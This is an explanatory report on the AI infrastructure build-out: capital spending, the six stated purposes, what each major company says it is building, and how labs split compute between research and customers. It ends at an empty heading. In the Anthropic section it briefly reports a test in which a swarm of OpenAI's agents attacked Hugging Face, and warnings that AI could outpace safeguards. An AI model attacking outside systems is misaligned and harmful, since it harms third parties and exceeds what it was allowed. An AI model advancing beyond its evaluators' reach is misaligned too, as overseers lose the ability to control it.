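# The stated goals of the AI infrastructure build-out, from search to AGI

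## What is being built, and for which six purposes?

The AI infrastructure build-out is the construction of very large data centres for developing artificial intelligence and running it for customers. It sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a handful of American technology companies pay for most of it. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Charles Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Executives at these companies and at AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly given six recurring reasons for the spending: better search, more productive office work, personal assistants, artificial friends, scientific discovery, and machines that match or surpass human intelligence.

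### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers. Before the AI boom, a data centre might have been a single building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, according to Fortune (2026). New ones can be campuses, such as the 875-acre site in Abilene, Texas, that supplies OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the site's construction and computing equipment will cost about $32 billion.

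The computers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 AI processors, placed close together so that they can exchange data quickly. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws ten kilowatts. The electricity turns into more heat than fans can remove, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water. Chillers expel the heat outdoors, in some designs by evaporating water. Much of the remaining equipment is electrical, including a grid connection, diesel generators for emergencies and often a gas-fired power station on site.

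All this machinery supplies compute, the processing power of AI chips. People measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic), chips, dollars or electrical power. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform that many.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. A model is the trained system, which OpenAI distinguishes from a product such as ChatGPT, through which people use the model. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions, and the industry calls this "serving" when the answers go to customers. Inference costs grow with every question people ask, while training costs depend on how ambitious the next model is. One data centre can do both, and once it is running, outsiders often do not know whose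 work it is doing.

Companies announce the size of these sites in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the average consumption of Seattle. At 100 kilowatts a rack, it could run at most 10,000 of Nvidia's racks, or 720,000 processors, if no power went to cooling. Power is a convenient measure partly because it allows comparison between chips of different makes and prices. It also does more than any other input to determine where a large data centre can be built. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American power generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

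Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of the build-out. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of capacity built in 2026 provides more compute than one built in 2023. Announced gigawatts are also only plans, and plans can shrink. The developer of the Goodnight site in Texas scaled back from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

### Who owns the machines and who rents them

Accountants class spending on long-lived assets as capital expenditure, or capex. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) lists the items it covers here: data centres, servers and power systems. A company spends the cash at once, but depreciation spreads the cost over the asset's useful life, so capex reduces profits only gradually. Much of the spending goes on assets with shorter lives than the word "infrastructure" suggests. Alphabet, Google's parent,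 told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. These firms, often called hyperscalers, use part of the capacity themselves, and those with cloud businesses rent out the rest. Their customers include the frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the best current level, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. S&P Global (2025) reported that Oracle is working with OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at Abilene, in a venture called Stargate. Google both rents out capacity and uses it for its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind.

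Renting makes it easy to overstate total spending on data centres. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks of spending trillions of dollars on them, much of that money would be rent, and another company would record the capital expenditure. Adding a lab's rental commitments to its landlord's capital expenditure counts the same building twice.

Until recently, the owners could pay for the build-out from their income. The usual test is free cash flow, which Epoch AI defines as cash from operations minus cash capex. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Its capex equalled 121% of its operating cash flow, and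 it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Outside investors are now funding part of the build-out.

### How much money, and whose

Published totals for capital spending differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different companies. The smallest group commonly counted is the four largest spenders. For 2025, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $134.7 billion for Amazon, $118 billion for Microsoft, $91.5 billion for Google and $72.2 billion for Meta, a total of $416 billion. For 2026, the companies' own guidance, as of October, is about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the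 same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Three of the four have hinted at their 2027 spending with phrases like "increase significantly", and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

With Oracle included, the 2025 figure is nearly half a trillion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The market researcher TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies, and on October 14 it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The research firm Dell'Oro estimates 2026 spending on all the world's data centres at more than $1 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

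| Companies counted | Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Platformonomics, Fitzgerald | $416bn | $720–740bn | about $1tn |
| Those four and Oracle | Epoch AI | nearly $500bn | $770bn if the earlier trend held | no figure |
| Those five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | TrendForce, via Telecompaper | about $465bn (implied by 106% growth) | $957bn | over $1.5tn |
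| All data centres worldwide | Dell'Oro, via IEEE ComSoc | no figure | over $1tn | no figure |

In the 2025 column, the total for nine companies is lower than the total for five, probably because the two totals define capex differently. Microsoft's reported capex includes new finance leases, under which a company in effect buys equipment on credit, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. Epoch AI rebuilt its total from regulatory filings to count capex the same way for all five companies. It also found that none of them discloses how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon's 2025 total includes close to $40 billion of spending outside its cloud business, much of it for warehouses and delivery. The totals also leave out some spending. For example, Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay to lease the buildings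 once they are ready.

Forecasts have so far been too low. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion in capital spending for eight of the nine companies. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reported that by August 2026 TrendForce expected all nine to spend $886.7 billion that year, nearly 90% of it from the five North American companies. Two months later, TrendForce raised its 2026 forecast to $957 billion. It has also raised its 2027 forecast from $1.3 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion.

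However, more spending does not mean proportionally more compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory chips will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capex rises by half. For every $100 spent in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 that $100 becomes $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. On those August figures, the entire increase goes to memory, and spending on processors, buildings and power falls slightly. TrendForce attributes the jump to heavy buying as well as soaring prices, so some of the money does buy more hardware, but it is unclear how much.

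### The six promises

The list of six purposes comes from a guide to the industry's ambitions that the New York Times published in September 2025. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted it as *What exactly are AI companies trying to build?* (2025). The reporters arranged the promises from "the very plausible to the fantastical" and asked why companies were pursuing each one and how close it was.

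| Promise | Motive, according to the Times | Verdict in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A better search engine | Search is the industry's most profitable business, with a market of billions of people | Hundreds of millions already use chatbots this way; profit is a challenge |
| More productive office work | Sales to businesses; AI that writes computer programs already brings in ample revenue | Many firms are trying it; no massive rollout yet |
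| An everything assistant | More ways to hold people's attention and sell them things | Small audiences; Amazon's Alexa unlikely to make money soon |
| AI friends | Subscriptions, or more time spent on sites that carry advertising | Years from a viable market |
| Scientific breakthroughs | A belief that the technology will transform life; some sales to drug companies | Unclear how to build it, or whether it is possible |
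| AI as smart as a human, or smarter | The wish to chase the largest goal imaginable | Many years away, perhaps decades or more |

The commercial case is weaker for the promises lower in the table. The first four each have customers or advertisers. The fifth has a modest business in Google's spinoff Isomorphic Labs, which aims to help drug companies use AI. The reporters found nobody who had explained how the sixth would make money. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them the motive for the whole race was "Fomo", the fear of missing out.

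These are one newspaper's judgements at one date, and AI executives disputed some of them even then. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre might arrive as early as 2026. The guide's spending figure was also soon out of date. The Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI planned to spend more than $325 billion on data centres in 2025. The first four alone had capex of $416 billion that year, or nearly $380 billion excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud business.

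### Goals, uses and revenue

A stated goal is what executives say they are trying to achieve, a use of compute is what the chips are doing on a given day, and a source of revenue is what somebody pays for. The three can differ within a single company, so the table does not show what share of the buildings serves each goal. The accounts are not divided by goal either.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind lab, says the company is pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the usual name for the sixth purpose. Google's capital spending also supports Search, YouTube, its cloud business, and the training and running of AI models. Platformonomics says the most common mistake people make about the company is assigning that spending to only one of these. Search is still Google's largest source of revenue, bringing in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald counted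 mentions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in companies' reports to investors for that quarter and found none in Google's or Amazon's.

The six promises also differ from current sources of revenue in other ways. Amazon gave its rebuilt Alexa free to Prime members, so the assistant uses compute but has little revenue of its own. Advertising is not among the six promises, yet AI already earns money there. Meta found that people were almost 7% more likely to click on advertisements made with new AI techniques.

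## What does each company say it is building?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to make very advanced AI benefit humanity. Neither mission statement mentions search engines, office software or companions, although both labs depend on selling products. The companies that own most of the data centres describe their goals in more varied ways, and their emphasis often changes with the audience.

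### What makes a statement informative

Outsiders learn more from a corporate statement when a false or empty one would hurt the speaker, for example through legal liability. A US company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact. Executives have more freedom on earnings calls, their quarterly conversations with financial analysts, because US law protects forecasts that come with a proper warning. An essay about the future of humanity carries even less risk, and courts generally treat vague optimism as sales talk wherever it appears.

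Dates and measurable results help because they let people tell whether a company has failed. If a company promises ten gigawatts of capacity by 2029, anyone can check in 2029, but nobody can show that a company has failed to "empower" people. Actions that lose a company money or customers are better evidence than dates or measurable results, because a company that did not mean what it said would have little reason to take them.

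### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its mission today is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divide the company's history into phases in their plan *Built for broad benefit* (June 8, 2026). OpenAI began by doing research toward AGI, then became a product company as well. It is now entering a phase in which its main task is to make advanced AI cheap, safe and easy enough for every person and organisation to use.

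OpenAI's plan has three goals. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, a system that does a large part of AI research itself. The second is to accelerate the economy through science and productivity while sharing the gains widely. The third is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use as they choose. These goals don't include search or friendship, but the economic goal covers both office work and scientific discovery, and "personal AGI" sounds like another name for the everything assistant.

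The automated researcher doesn't fit neatly into any of the six purposes. It is a way of reaching the sixth, but Altman and Pachocki also present it as a safety measure, because they expect to need AI's help with alignment, the hard research problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They also expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so the same system would speed up both the risks and the work to reduce them. They propose international coordination, including the power to slow frontier development when needed, but do not commit OpenAI to slowing down by itself.

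Of OpenAI's goals, only the automated researcher has a date, March 2028, and OpenAI hedges it. Its "internal belief" is that AI "may" by then do "a significant fraction" of its research alongside human staff. OpenAI doesn't say how large that fraction is, so it could declare success at almost any level. The economic goal has no growth rate, and the personal AGI has no price or deadline.

In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) listed five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He admitted that some of the company's behaviour looks weird, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributed it to a belief in universal prosperity. The admission is more credible than the explanation because it does not flatter the company. The principles are weak commitments, because under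 "adaptability" Altman reserved the right to revise them and promised only to be open about when and why.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gave customer demand as the reason to build, along with a commercial loop in which revenue from better models pays for more compute. The two accounts can both be true, since people who use ChatGPT for free create demand but not much revenue. If demand weakened, a firm that builds for its customers would cut back, while one that builds for universal prosperity might continue with borrowed money.

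The April 29 post also contains OpenAI's most checkable claim. In January 2025 the company committed to securing ten gigawatts of American capacity by 2029, and it says it passed that mark little more than a year later, having added over three gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Secured capacity can be under contract without yet being in operation. OpenAI did name one finished result from the programme, its GPT-5.5 model, which it trained at the Abilene site.

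### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reviewed incorporation documents that another researcher had obtained from the state. The 2021 version committed Anthropic to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later documents changed the wording slightly, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gives the purpose as "the long-term benefit of humanity". The purpose is legally binding, but it doesn't commit the company to any product, date or level of capability, and it leaves the directors to interpret "responsible".

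Dario Amodei's essays are more specific. He trained as a biologist and says he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he names biomedicine as the likely source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Outsiders can check that claim between 2031 and 2036, though "could" makes it less than a firm prediction.

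*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains why Anthropic builds AI despite being so worried about it. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He expects that if Anthropic builds carefully and still succeeds commercially, other companies will copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits to a "real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, but a company that leads also accelerates the whole field. He thinks a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

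Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic took the easiest on its own, by giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The other two depend on rival companies and governments. Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had begun work, so Anthropic kept that promise quickly.

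*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a national security risk. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose a customer to keep a stated limit, but weaker evidence that it would give up its technical lead, which slowing down might require.

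The public-benefit sentence also leaves out the business. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Anthropic left its total compute commitments blank in the first version of its prospectus. The amended version put them at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Commitments this large suggest confidence, and Anthropic disclosed them in a document that exposes it to lawsuits. But the total doesn't show which goal Anthropic is confident about, because the company told investors that it needs compute both to train competitive models and to serve customers.

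### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025, that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta aimed to bring a personal version of it to everyone. It would help people pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends to those they care about. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

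Zuckerberg presented this as a disagreement with rivals who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. The contrast has since become less clear, because Altman and Pachocki also promise every person an AI to direct as they choose and reject automating everything. The two companies differ more in how they would earn money. Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising, so it gains when people spend time with an assistant, even if they never pay for it.

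Zuckerberg's letter doesn't define superintelligence or a measure of success, and its only time frame is a remark that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. Before 2025 he had emphasized releasing Meta's models for anyone to download, but in the letter he wrote that safety concerns would require care about what to release.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google's original mission was to organise the world's information, and Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Hassabis connected the two in May 2025, describing a plan to turn Google's Gemini model into a "universal AI assistant" that could plan and act for its user. He called this a milestone on the way to AGI. Google is unusual in that nearly all six purposes extend something it already runs, from Search and office software to DeepMind's work in biology, so it can give a product or research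 reason for almost any data centre.

For several years Microsoft could not freely claim the sixth purpose, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction. Within two weeks Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that stay under human control and serve particular human needs. His three examples were an AI companion for everyone, expert-level medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy. The timing suggests that Microsoft's earlier reticence about AGI was partly due to the contract, so a company's silence about AGI is weak evidence that it isn't interested.

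Amazon's leaders talk mostly about agents. In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that he expected billions of agents, in every company and field, and that Amazon would need fewer office staff as a result. This was an uncomfortable thing to tell his own workforce, which makes it more likely that he believed it. Amazon opened an "AGI lab" in San Francisco in late 2024, but the lab's first task was to build agents that can use software and websites.

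### SpaceX and Alibaba

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI that would try to understand the universe, and merged the company into SpaceX in February 2026. In a May 2026 filing for buyers of its shares, SpaceX claimed to have found the largest market in human history that a company could act on, worth $28.5 trillion, and credited most of it to AI, according to a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界, *Anthropic抛出30万亿美元TAM“超级叙事”* (2026). The figure is a "total addressable market", the revenue a company would collect in a year if it won every possible customer, and does not commit SpaceX to pursuing any part of that market.

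Chinese companies state similar aims. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, roughly $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The spending makes the statement more credible, but Alibaba would need many of the same machines for its business of renting computing power to other firms.

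### The companies against the six purposes

In the table, "headline" means a company's leaders have named the purpose in the general statements described above or in the company's mission. "Product" means the company offers something for the purpose without making it a central aim, and "absent" means neither applies.

| Company | Search | Office work | Assistant | Companions | Science | AGI or beyond |
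|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Product | Headline | Headline | Absent | Headline | Headline |
| Anthropic | Product | Product | Product | Absent | Headline | Headline |
| Meta | Product | Product | Headline | Product | Absent | Headline |
| Google | Headline | Product | Headline | Absent | Headline | Headline |
| Microsoft | Product | Headline | Product | Headline | Headline | Headline |
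| Amazon | Product | Headline | Headline | Absent | Product | Absent, apart from the lab's name |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Product | Product | Product | Product | Headline | Headline |
| Alibaba | Product | Product | Product | Product | Product | Headline |

Seven of the eight companies make AGI or something beyond it a headline goal, although that goal had the weakest commercial case in the New York Times guide. Search is a headline goal only at Google, and companions only at Microsoft, where Suleyman's "companion" is as much a helper at work as a friend. "Absent" in the companions column means that the company offers no product designed for companionship, though people may still use its chatbot that way.

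The table gives the same label to very different claims. Anthropic's "headline" entry under AGI is based on the phrases "advanced AI" in a legal document and "powerful AI" in its chief executive's essays, while Alibaba's is based on a conference speech.

### One company, several audiences

On the day Zuckerberg published his letter, he repeated its vision on Meta's earnings call, then listed the areas in which AI would help the business: better advertising, more engaging apps, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and devices. The letter does not mention advertising, the first item on that list. Google's reports to investors differ in a similar way from Hassabis's talk of AGI.

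Anthropic's statements allow the fullest comparison because the company addressed the public, private investors and the stock market within a few months in 2026. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion, according to Dina (2026), *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. People familiar with the matter said the company had reached the figure by considering all the work that AI models could do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, notes that this is about the size of the US economy. Analysts called the figure as much marketing as mathematics.

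In June, Amodei had written publicly that lasting job losses were dangerous and that Anthropic tried to help customers do more with the staff they had instead of only cutting costs. His essay is in tension with the $30 trillion market estimate, which depends on counting work that people are now paid to do, because he hoped people would keep doing much of that work. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since a market estimate does not predict that AI will replace every worker.

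Anthropic's prospectus contains a letter from the founders about realising AI's benefits and avoiding its dangers, followed by a long list of risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that this section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

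These warnings are less revealing than they look. A company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if it happens, so lawyers prefer to include too much. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) also complains that the warnings cover the harm to shareholders and say little about the harm to everyone else. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, argues that Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. The prospectus looks alarming next to other companies' filings, but milder than the 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity that Amodei has given in public.

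The widest gap concerns recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic filed its prospectus the next month. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement, under the name "closing the loop", is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In November Amodei asked for laws that set speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.

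A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still keep racing until the rule exists. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in much this way, taking it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares. On either reading, Anthropic has so far given up little by calling for a slowdown. It would give up more by supporting a binding limit strict enough to delay its own next model.

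## How much computing power goes to research and how much to customers?

A chip can't train a new model and serve customers at the same time. When chips are scarce, a lab that uses them for research gives up sales, so how it divides its compute is better evidence of its priorities than a mission statement. In 2024 and 2025, the labs for which estimates exist put at least half of their compute spending into research. But those labs and their closest rivals probably ran less than half of the world's AI chips.

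The split of computing power between research and customers does not show whether a lab is pursuing AGI or better products, because a lab trying to build AGI would run many of the same experiments as one trying to build a better coding tool.

### How four labs divide their spending

Labs rarely disclose how they use their compute, so most available figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Research compute here includes running experiments, generating training data and final training runs.

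| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5bn | about $2bn | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

OpenAI's total for 2024 is consistent with its reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists alongside a bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. Between the two years, research spending rose by more than half but fell as a share of the total, while inference spending roughly quadrupled. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research fell to 30% of that, it would still receive $15 billion, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

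The Anthropic estimate is less reliable. Epoch AI based it on reports in The Information, a technology news site, which said that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. The same reports gave a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs came to $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treats all of that as inference compute. Some of these numbers were projections from December 2025. The revenue projection was close to the $4.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus later gave, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

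MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their figures come from those accounts instead of press reports, though Z.ai's research figure covers only fees to outside providers and omits hardware it owns. A high research share can result from few sales as well as great ambition, and low sales partly explain the high shares at both companies. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the nine months its figures cover and Z.ai had $27 million in its six months, so neither had many customers to serve.

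### Experiments cost more than final training runs

Before the final training run that produces a named model, a lab tests ideas at small scale, uses existing models to generate data, and trains models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. That was 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, including inference. The share of research compute was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

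For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu divided the number of operations needed to train each released model by the number a chip performs in an hour. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, Denain and Wu assumed the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their rated speed during the main phase of training.

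The MiniMax result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the calculation still counts the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research spending at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while the table above has $142 million for the last three of those quarters. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research in the last quarter of 2024.

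All these shares measure spending, and the shares of computation could differ. Experiments fail, wait in queues and leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

Even with these doubts, it is hard to describe OpenAI's 2024 research budget as the cost of making that year's products, because around nine-tenths of it went on working out what to train, preparing data and training models it never released. Some of that work would have improved later products, and OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for so much of it if it had expected its current models to satisfy customers for long.

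### Anthropic's bill in 2026

The newest figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew much faster, so compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. That quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

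These totals combine research with serving customers, but serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue. If it still took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the 2025 estimate, it would have cost about $7 billion in that quarter, more than the whole compute bill. At 30 cents per dollar, serving would have cost $3.5 billion, or 62% of the compute bill. At 20 cents, it would have cost $2.3 billion, or 41%. Research could therefore have been either the smaller or the larger part of Anthropic's compute by mid-2026, depending on the share of revenue spent on serving, which can't be determined from these totals.

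Anthropic's compute spending then rose relative to its revenue, reversing part of the earlier improvement. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its revenue was about $17 billion, so it spent just under 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The increase could reflect more research, capacity rented ahead of demand, or higher prices.

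Anthropic's contracts for future capacity don't settle the split between research and customers either. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to decide which work runs on which chips, across several cloud companies. Because Anthropic can move its work around this way, it can sign a contract before deciding how to use the chips.

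### Most of the world's AI chips worked for somebody else

Epoch AI compares labs that use different hardware by converting every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor, based on the chip's rated speed at a kind of low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research and inference together.

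| Lab | H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m (1.25–2.19m) | Its disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m (1.01–2.55m) | Google's chips, multiplied by an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19m (0.84–1.72m) | A leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m (0.61–1.64m) | Meta's chips, multiplied by an estimated share |
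| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62m (0.55–0.70m) | Its data centres, mainly in Memphis |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. Epoch AI also calculated it from OpenAI's cloud bill and rental prices, and got 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure comes from a competitor with an interest in the comparison. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how much computing power each parent company gives its AI lab, and it describes the Meta assumption as "vibe-sy".

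The five central estimates add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which leaves 16 million in operation and means the five labs used 38% of the world's AI compute. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, bringing the share back to a little below half. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute under either assumption.

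Nobody has a full account of what the other chips did. One large use is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Commentators guessed in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's AI processors, and Google's advertising business is similar in size to Meta's. Other chips ran models that anyone can download, or trained and ran smaller companies' models. Image and video generation, robotics and biology also use AI chips. Much of this work earns money today and has little to do with AGI, which is a reason not to treat the whole build-out as a bet on AGI.

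The labs' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was growing even faster. If two labs with 20% of the total kept quadrupling their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the overall growth can continue for long.

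### Why Jassy and the labs can both be right

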